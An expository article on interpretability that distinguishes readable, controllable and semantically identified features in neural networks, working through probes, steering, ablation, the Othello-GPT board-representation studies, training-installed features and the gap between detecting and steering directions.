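# Readable, Controllable and Identified Features in Neural Networks: Why Three Claims Come Apart

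## What it takes to call a feature readable, controllable or identified

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work looks for features, which are internal patterns that go with a property a person can name, such as the language of a text, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. When researchers write that a network "has a feature" for a property, they can mean that a person can determine the property from the network's internal numbers, that changing those numbers changes what the network does, or that the numbers represent the named property itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. A study can establish any one of these claims without establishing the others.

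### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and attaches to each a long list of numbers, called activations, that change from layer to layer. Most current models keep them in a residual stream, a vector that each layer adds to. If *z*ᵢ is the vector that enters layer *i* and *f*ᵢ is the function the layer applies to it, the next layer receives *z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ).

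A direction is a vector in this space. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a number that measures how far the activation extends that way. Many researchers suppose that networks store information as a sum of such directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as *x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ, where each *v* stands for one feature and each *a* for how strongly it is present. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and few are active at once, projecting *x* onto *v*₁ roughly recovers *a*₁. A network may hold more features than it has dimensions, in which case the directions overlap and each projection includes small contributions from other features. A feature in this sense is a direction, or a small subspace, that someone proposes as a unit of what the network represents, whether or not anyone knows what it means.

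The usual way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. A linear probe computes *w*·*x* + *b* and compares the result with a threshold, so its weights *w* are a direction. Another way is to compute the mean difference, which is the average activation of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. A third way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAE directions have no labels at first, so people or other models add them afterwards.

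Studies often report AUROC for a probe that separates two groups. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm. That choice matters for a monitor, a detector that flags a deployed model's inputs or outputs for action.

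Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took the difference in mean activations at layer 40 between items on which a model's responses derailed and the rest, scaled it to unit length, and added *α* times the result at every token position while the model wrote. It used half of its 100 items for training and half for testing, with a run at *α* = 0 as the control. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. For a unit vector *v*, it replaces the activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*, which has no component along *v*.

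### Three claims and an invented French probe

A feature is readable if a probe predicts the property from activations on inputs that played no part in its training.

A feature is controllable if changing it changes behaviour in the intended way, and does so more than random changes of equal size. The comparison is necessary because any large enough change disturbs a model. The output also has to remain usable. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures both how often strengthening a feature for, say, coffee brings coffee into the text and how much coherence the text loses. On 210 open-ended prompts and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, the interventions often damaged the writing and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

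A feature is semantically identified if evidence independent of the method used to find it rules out other meanings that would fit the same reading and steering results. This requires testing the feature on inputs for which those meanings predict different readings.

An invented example shows why the last test is separate. Suppose someone trains a probe for "this text is French" on articles from a French and an English encyclopaedia, and it labels 98% of 1,000 new articles correctly. The property is readable, at least in articles like these. But French language, French subject matter and accented letters nearly always occur together in such a collection. Suppose they are all present or all absent in 960 of the new articles. In 20 others, the accents don't match the language (French typed on an English keyboard, English full of cafés and résumés), and in the last 20, the subject doesn't (a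 French article on Ohio, an English one on Lyon). A probe that responded only to accents would score 98%, as would one that responded only to subject, or one that responded to the language itself and made 20 ordinary mistakes. The list of errors would help, because only those 40 mismatched articles could reveal that a probe was responding to accents or subject. If the collection contained no such articles, the errors couldn't show which property the probe responded to.

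Steering does not identify the feature either. The researcher takes the difference between the model's mean activations on French and English articles and adds it while the model continues an English prompt. The model switches to French, and random vectors of the same length leave it in English, so the feature is controllable. But the two sets of articles differ on average in subject and accents as well as language. Adding the vector changes all of these together, and any of them could have caused the switch. Even a vector that represented only "France as a subject" might make a model switch to French, since so much of the writing about France in its training data is in French.

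Real experiments have the same structure. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) averaged layer-16 activations over Wikipedia documents in several languages and subtracted one average from another. Adding the English-to-Chinese vector often made the model predict a Chinese character next. The paper used languages with different scripts so that a single token would reveal the language, but this also means that a Chinese character doesn't show whether the vector changed the language or only the script.

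To separate the French rivals, the researcher needs texts in which the three properties come apart:

| New text | Reading if the probe tracks language | If it tracks subject | If it tracks accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French cornbread recipe, typed without accents | high | low | low |
| An English history of Lyon, without accents | low | high | low |
| An English note on résumés for a café in Ohio | low | low | high |

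If many texts of each kind give the pattern in the language column, the researcher can rule out subject and accents as explanations. If all three kinds give middling readings, the probe's weights mix the properties and no single label is right. The researcher can also build the steering vector from French and English versions of the same articles, with the accents stripped, so that only the language differs. The probe might still respond to any language other than English, which the table would not show but a test on an Italian recipe would. Identification is always relative to the explanations that someone has thought of and tested.

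Neuroscientists know the problem from visual cortex. Simple cells there respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if correlation were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of texture all at once.

### Controls on reading

A high score can also come from the probe itself, because a probe with enough capacity and labelled data can learn a task from activations that do little more than tell words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, which gives every word one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it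 fixed, so if "cat" drew the label for adverbs, every "cat" counted as an adverb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, and the difference, 4.5 points, is its selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer does nearly as well on random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer tag slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer are more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

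The check assumes that the activations do not already contain the information needed to predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper had suggested the opposite. If the activations identify each word, any fixed mapping from words to labels is easier to learn, so low selectivity does not always reflect a flaw in the probe.

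Researchers still train control probes on random labels, and the better versions design those labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore trained one set of control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models.

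The French probe would pass the original control task even if it tracked accents instead of language, because accents are a real pattern in text and a probe that responded to them would outdo random labels just as easily. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test by distinguishing weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data of the same kind as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after the experimenters change the inputs on which the property depends. In the paper's example, a probe predicts the height of whatever object a robot is instructed to pick up. If that object was a red mug throughout training, the probe may have learned to track red mugs, in which case it would fail when the instruction names a blue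 bowl.

The experimenters mainly studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe predicted task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The experimenters then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from pear to apple, but kept the images the same. The probe's prediction hardly changed, although the arm was now making no progress on the instructed task. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

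They then trained a new probe, at a deeper layer, on data that included swapped instructions labelled as zero progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable. That conclusion is generous, because their definition requires generalisation without retraining, and the new probe had been trained on the same kind of change that was meant to test it. A detector of any mismatch between the instruction and the arm's movements would give the same readings.

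### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text, loses when the information is removed. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected the activations to remove the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

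Removing coarse part of speech from BERT's representations lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so most of the loss was specific to part of speech. A probe could read the starts of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for guessing the most common label, but removing them left word prediction almost unchanged, at 94.00% before and 94.21% after. These figures come from runs in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%. The readability of phrase starts did not reflect their importance to the model in either setting.

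In another test, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions to remove syntactic dependency labels. Word prediction accuracy collapsed to 7.05%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.31%, so the collapse alone doesn't show that BERT depends on syntax. They also gave the model the deleted labels again and retrained its later layers. This fully restored performance for coarse part of speech but only brought it to 73.78% for dependency labels, so deleting those labels had removed other information too.

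*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside a single probe. It decomposes the direction of a probe in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and ablates them in sets of equal size. Ablating features that the probe shared with the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe's reading can therefore depend partly on features that have little effect on the model's answer.

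Wattenberg and Viégas call this pattern the predict/control discrepancy: the vector that best predicts a behaviour differs from the one that best steers it. A probe may have picked up a correlation that plays no causal role. They also give an example, which they describe as speculative, where the discrepancy arises even though both vectors represent toxicity. In it, a layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's, *t*′ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *At*ᵢ₋₁. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, toxicity now appears along *v* for the current word and along *Av* for the word before. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, may learn *Av* and detect toxic prompts well. But if later layers compute the next word mainly from *v*, subtracting *Av* will leave most of the toxicity in place.

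The gap between reading a feature and controlling it is well documented. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies models under conflicting instructions, steering with the direction that best separated the activations raised the behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four separate probes raised the score to 0.530. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that probes do best at layers where the information has become fully separable, while steering generally works best at earlier layers, before the output token is settled. The literature survey in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also reports the reverse gap, where steering works but probing fails.

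A failure to steer is harder to interpret than a success. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, on gambling and investment stories in which an earlier gain or loss was either settled or still on paper. People take different risks in the two situations. A direction built from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished settled from paper outcomes on new prompts. Adding it at five strengths on 648 prompts did not change the median wager or the median risk choice, though only about 480 answers at each strength were usable. These results support the paper's conclusion that a successful reading is not enough to show that a model relies on what was read, but they don't establish that the model makes no use of the distinction. To check whether steering had any effect, Walsh and Barkett also steered the model while it classified the stories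 as settled or paper. Accuracy was near chance before and after, the check used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Without a task on which steering clearly works, a null result may only show that the steering was ineffective.

Other null results are open to similar doubts. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth value perfectly, but pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical activation size produced no ordered change in the model's answers. The rate of truthful answers started at zero, so the experiment could have detected only an increase. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe task progress as strongly decodable but not steerable, but they base the two claims on different probes. The probe that responded to swapped instructions was at layer 10, while the one they steered with was at layer 0. The push at layer 0 no longer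 showed up in the readings by the next layer. Little of it reached the parts of the network that choose the movement, so the experiment could not show whether those parts use progress.

### What each kind of evidence can support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) organize these difficulties using the ladder of causation, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns associations, or whether A goes with B. The middle rung concerns interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

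The running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may do the same job, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

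Evidence from the right rung may still fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. After the encyclopaedia test, the French probe's class contains language, subject and accents. The steering experiment does not shrink this class, but the cornbread recipe does. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example for methods that learn features from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover either separately, however much data there is. They illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

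Joshi and colleagues hold that fixing the meaning of a feature requires counterfactual evidence. The French case suggests that weaker evidence can be enough. Comparing the probe's readings on recipes and histories still shows only association, but the texts are chosen well enough to rule out rival interpretations that someone has named. The requirement is more convincing for claims about the model's own computation, where the question is whether the model arrives at its answer through that feature.

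A pilot study graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing how strong a claim the method supported with how strong a claim the wording made. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The grading depended on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by convention, so the result measures how researchers word their claims, not how often their findings are wrong.

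One objection is that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the pragmatic view that interpretability should be judged by success at well-chosen practical tasks. This is reasonable for many purposes. A company that sorts its mail with the French probe doesn't need to know what the probe tracks until customers start writing on phones and leaving out accents. Joshi and colleagues respond, roughly, that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in the real application.

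### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state represent a property rather than merely correlate with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their answers into tests for language models. A pattern of activations should carry information about a property, the system should use that information for its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

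The information criterion is the same as readability, so a successful probe meets it. Harding's use criterion requires an ablation that makes the model perform worse. The ablation must reduce what every plausible probe can recover, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, and it must leave everything else in the activation unchanged. Successful steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally depends on that direction.

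The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To call the internal state mistaken, we have to know what it was supposed to represent. Suppose the French feature is strongly active on an English history of Lyon, and the model replies in French. If the feature represents French language, it has misrepresented the text. If it represents French subject matter, it was correct, and later layers caused the error. The criterion therefore can't tell us what a feature represents, because we have to know that before we can apply it.

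*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts Harding's information condition almost unchanged and something close to the use condition, but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding defends that criterion by arguing that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. The 2025 paper's reply is that neither explains anything alone, so the capacity for error should not be a criterion for whether a state is a representation.

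## A board-game model whose internal board can be read, edited and named

The three claims come closest to all being true in a small network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. One move can flip discs along several lines, so the list of squares played doesn't directly show which colour each disc is now.

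In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on records of Othello games. Their model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input is only a list of squares, such as C5, C6, D6, without the board, the rules or the colour of the player making each move. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random.

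On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. A copy trained on human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

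### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises the possibility that the probe, which has a hidden layer, computed the board state and the model did not. The untrained network provides partial evidence against this. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on that network, so it could not reconstruct the board from a scrambled record of the moves. But the trained model might have computed most of the board state and the probe the rest.

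The editing experiment tested whether the model uses the board state that the probe reads. Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for that square. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and only further edits made the change last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that controlling a board may require edits at several layers, even though one layer may be enough to read it.

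For each edited board, Li and colleagues compared the *N* legal moves with the model's top *N* predictions and counted both the illegal moves the model included and the legal ones it missed. The edits lowered the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially informative because the model cannot have memorised a game that leads to an impossible board.

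The baseline is the unedited model rather than one given a random change of equal size. However, a random change would be very unlikely to produce the exact list of legal moves on the new board.

### Black or white, mine or theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Using the same model, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe for mine, theirs or empty was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, while a linear probe for black, white or empty never got above about 75%.

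Three moves are enough to show how the labels differ. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black opens at C5 and captures D5, which lies between C5 and E5. White replies at C6 and recaptures D5 along the diagonal to E4. Black then plays D6 and captures D5 again, this time between D6 and D4.

| Position after | Next to move | Disc on D4 | Disc on D5 |
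|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| White plays C6 | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |
| Black plays D6 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |

D4 stays black throughout, so it alternates between belonging to the player about to move and belonging to their opponent. Each player captures D5 on their turn, so its colour changes every turn, but it always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move.

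If the model stores ownership along one direction, a probe must also use whose turn it is to convert ownership into colour, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. A linear probe gives each number a fixed weight, so it cannot reverse the meaning of one number according to the value of another, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The textbook's suspicion was therefore probably half right, in that the model had computed the state of the board and Li and colleagues' probe translated it into colours.

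Ownership is the more natural label for this task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players in turn, and that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found direct signs of this distinction in the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads attended only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

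The first edits worked even though the label was wrong because, on any single turn, changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner. Both labels therefore describe the same edit. In the terms of the previous section, colour and ownership belonged to the same equivalence class, so successful editing could not distinguish them.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit that does separate them. To make a disc "mine", they added that square's "mine" vector to the residual stream at every layer. This lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc lowered the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The same "mine" vector makes a disc black on Black's turn and white on White's, as expected if it represents ownership, whereas a vector for the colour black would make the disc black on either player's turn.

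### How the rules help to establish meaning

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a deterministic process in which each move changes the board in exactly one way, so a researcher can calculate the correct state of every square after every move. The game's rules also give the list of legal moves for any board, including one that a researcher creates by editing the model's activations. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model should write if its activations represented a request as slightly more harmful.

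The rules also let a researcher calculate other things the probe might be detecting, which makes those alternatives easy to test. One alternative is that the probe detects only who placed the disc on a square and ignores later flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, including which player had last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without using the model's activations. The classifiers predicted colour with 80% accuracy and ownership with 81%.

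In Garg's tests on 1,000 games, a linear probe for colour reached only 74%, below the 81% baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. The linear probe for ownership reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This is strong evidence against the rival explanation, although the study is a preprint by a single researcher, and Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher.

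Another rival meaning is "just flipped". Every disc that has just flipped belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, as D5 does in all three positions above. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT has a linear feature for this property too, and in a version of the editing test, subtracting it lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. If researchers had tested a direction only on newly flipped discs, they could easily have confused the two meanings. The meanings differ for D4, which is "theirs" after the first and third moves although nobody has flipped it. In a long game, most of an opponent's discs were not just flipped either, so a probe that responded only to new flips could not be 99.6% accurate.

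### Many local rules

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", meaning an internal model of the process that produces its data. This claim is broader than the claim that certain directions represent who owns each square, and most later objections are to the broader claim.

If the model first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the complete board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, and more often towards the end. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. The model may use a shortcut late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. However, editing the board in late positions still lowered errors from 1.99 to 0.11,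 so the model still uses the board at that stage.

A second complication is that much of the computation seems to consist of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that found a neuron (a single unit inside a layer) that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule of thumb doesn't check whether the line ends in one of the mover's own discs, so it will sometimes mark discs that have not flipped. A model made of many such rules can still get nearly every board right if the rules correct one another, but it has not learned the compact rule for flipping discs given in the game's instructions.

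Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart with at most four questions in a row about the board or the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each square, they chose two different patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, and ablated the neurons associated with the first pattern. On the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where only the first pattern was present, compared with 0.76% where only the second was present. This tenfold difference shows that the neurons are specific to their patterns. But the move kept more than a tenth of its original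 probability in about two thirds of the positions with the first pattern, so these neurons cannot be the only mechanism. Singh and colleagues also cite other work that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't follow local rules.

The local rules make the model look less like a tidy program for Othello, but they are not evidence against the ownership labels. The trees test whether particular squares are mine, theirs or empty, and they did about as well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with readings along the probe directions. This is limited support for the labels, because a tree can use only the properties that the researchers supply. The method would leave unexplained any neurons that respond to a property they didn't include.

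### Does the same board always lead to the same predictions?

A model that tracks the board should make the same predictions whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves were swapped for other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

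Cao and colleagues infer that a model can make almost entirely legal predictions and have an almost perfectly readable board while probably relying on memorised patterns. The championship model is a poor example of this because, in Li and colleagues' tests, its top prediction was illegal about one time in twenty, and the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games. The objection does restrict the finding to the model trained on random games, since training on Othello moves doesn't guarantee a reliable internal board.

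In their own experiments on that model, Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves and found that the total rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is much higher than Li and colleagues' 0.01%, which counted only the top prediction. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell which kind of rule a move had broken. A detector that needed no labels, based on how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, had an AUROC of 0.68, or about 0.75 when applied to SAE features. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so these results show only that rule violations are readable.

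Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the world-model claim. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board layout without supervision. The models also learned very similar board features, so the internal board is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. The local-rules objection remains, however, because models trained on the same game could all learn similar rules of thumb.

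For the model trained on random games, the ownership directions meet all three criteria. They are readable on new games, edits along them have the predicted effects, and the evidence rules out colour, placement and recent flips as their meaning. Researchers still disagree about how the model computes the board and how much of its behaviour depends on it.

### Features installed by training

In Othello, researchers can use the rules of the game to check what a feature means after finding it. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tried to set the meanings of features in advance. They took Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They gave each concept one to four dimensions, which they intended to be high when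 the text the model was writing required knowledge of that concept and zero otherwise.

At first, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the reserved dimensions at every layer while the model learned to predict text. They then stopped supplying the values and penalised the model when its own values were wrong. After training on 50,000 synthetic texts, the model set the dimensions reliably from layer 5 onwards, according to the paper.

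To test control, Ye and Cui fixed the reserved dimensions at chosen values while the model wrote. With "animals" and "dogs" on, the model responded to a request for a funny story by writing about a mischievous dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals" off and "food" on, it responded to a question about its favourite animal by changing the subject to cooking. These examples suggest that the dimensions are controllable, but the paper gives no success rates or comparison with random changes.

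Ye and Cui also claim that the model came to depend on the reserved dimensions and that its other representations of the same concepts weakened. They trained probes on the original model and then on the 3,056 unreserved dimensions of the new one. Average accuracy for the five installed concepts fell from 82.3% to 71.9%, while accuracy for finance, which they had not installed, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. So some of the information became harder to read outside the reserved dimensions, but much of it remained. A direct test of dependence would switch off the reserved dimensions for many prompts and measure how much worse the model became at writing about each concept.

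Some dependence on the reserved dimensions would not be surprising. The first stage of training gave the model accurate information there about the text it had to predict. Using that information would improve its predictions, so ordinary training rewarded doing so, even though Ye and Cui say that nothing in their training required the model to use those dimensions. The paper describes the first stage as a way to "build dependence".

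Even the meaning of the "dogs" dimensions is not fully certain. Other language models wrote the training texts after being told which concepts to involve, so these dimensions learned to detect whatever the "dogs" texts had in common. The labels rule out the simplest alternative, that the dimensions detect only the word "dog", because some of the texts required knowledge of dogs without mentioning them. Ruling out subtler alternatives would take the same kind of test as for any other probe. The method also needs reliable labels, which are easier to get for dogs than for deception.

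Ye and Cui argue that features are both readable and controllable because storing a concept in one place is efficient. Their experiment can't establish this for features that arise in ordinary training, because they chose the place themselves and supplied the correct value there at every layer. Without that signal, a model may spread a concept over many directions or keep several copies of it. Even in their model, a researcher who didn't know about the reserved dimensions could train a probe on the others and detect programming with 93.2% accuracy, perhaps from a copy that the model hardly uses any more.

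## Truth and sentiment: the best detecting direction is not the best steering direction

In the Othello experiments, the same direction could be used to read a disc's owner and to change it, but in language models the direction that best detects a concept often steers poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested that a probe that detects well but steers poorly may depend on a correlation with no causal role, or on a transformed copy of the information that later layers use. The gap can also appear when neither is true. Even if a network stores a concept along only one direction, the best detector usually points in a different direction, because it also has to cancel whatever else varies along the concept's direction.

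### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal, and in another of the paper's examples it gets twice as much. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place. To avoid such errors, Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which gives the strength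 of the signal in each channel.

In a language model, the channels are the dimensions of the activation. Let Δ*μ* be the mean difference for a concept, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. A probe with weights *w* gives each example the score *w*·*x*. If we draw one example from each class at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of *w*·Δ*μ* and a variance of 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, then

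AUROC = Φ( *w*·Δ*μ* / √(2*w*ᵀΣ*w*) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The best detector makes this fraction as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives Σ*w* ∝ Δ*μ*, so the best detector is *w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ*μ*. The same equation also works in reverse, since multiplying the best detector by the covariance returns the mean difference. (Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data instead of the within-class covariance, but here that changes only the length of the result.) The two directions coincide in special cases, for example when activations vary equally in every direction.

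Some numbers make this concrete. Suppose the signal averages 2 units higher in one class than in the other, and its own noise and the heartbeat each have a variance of 1. The classes differ only on the first axis, so Δ*μ* = (2, 0). The first axis has a variance of 2 because it contains both sources of variation, the second has a variance of 1, and the shared heartbeat gives them a covariance of 1:

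Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

Then Σ⁻¹Δ*μ* = (2, −2), which points along (1, −1). Multiplying (1, −1) by Σ gives (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference. Projecting onto (1, −1) gives a gap of 2 between the class means and a variance of 1, so its AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Projecting onto the mean difference gives the same gap but a variance of 2, so its AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.84.

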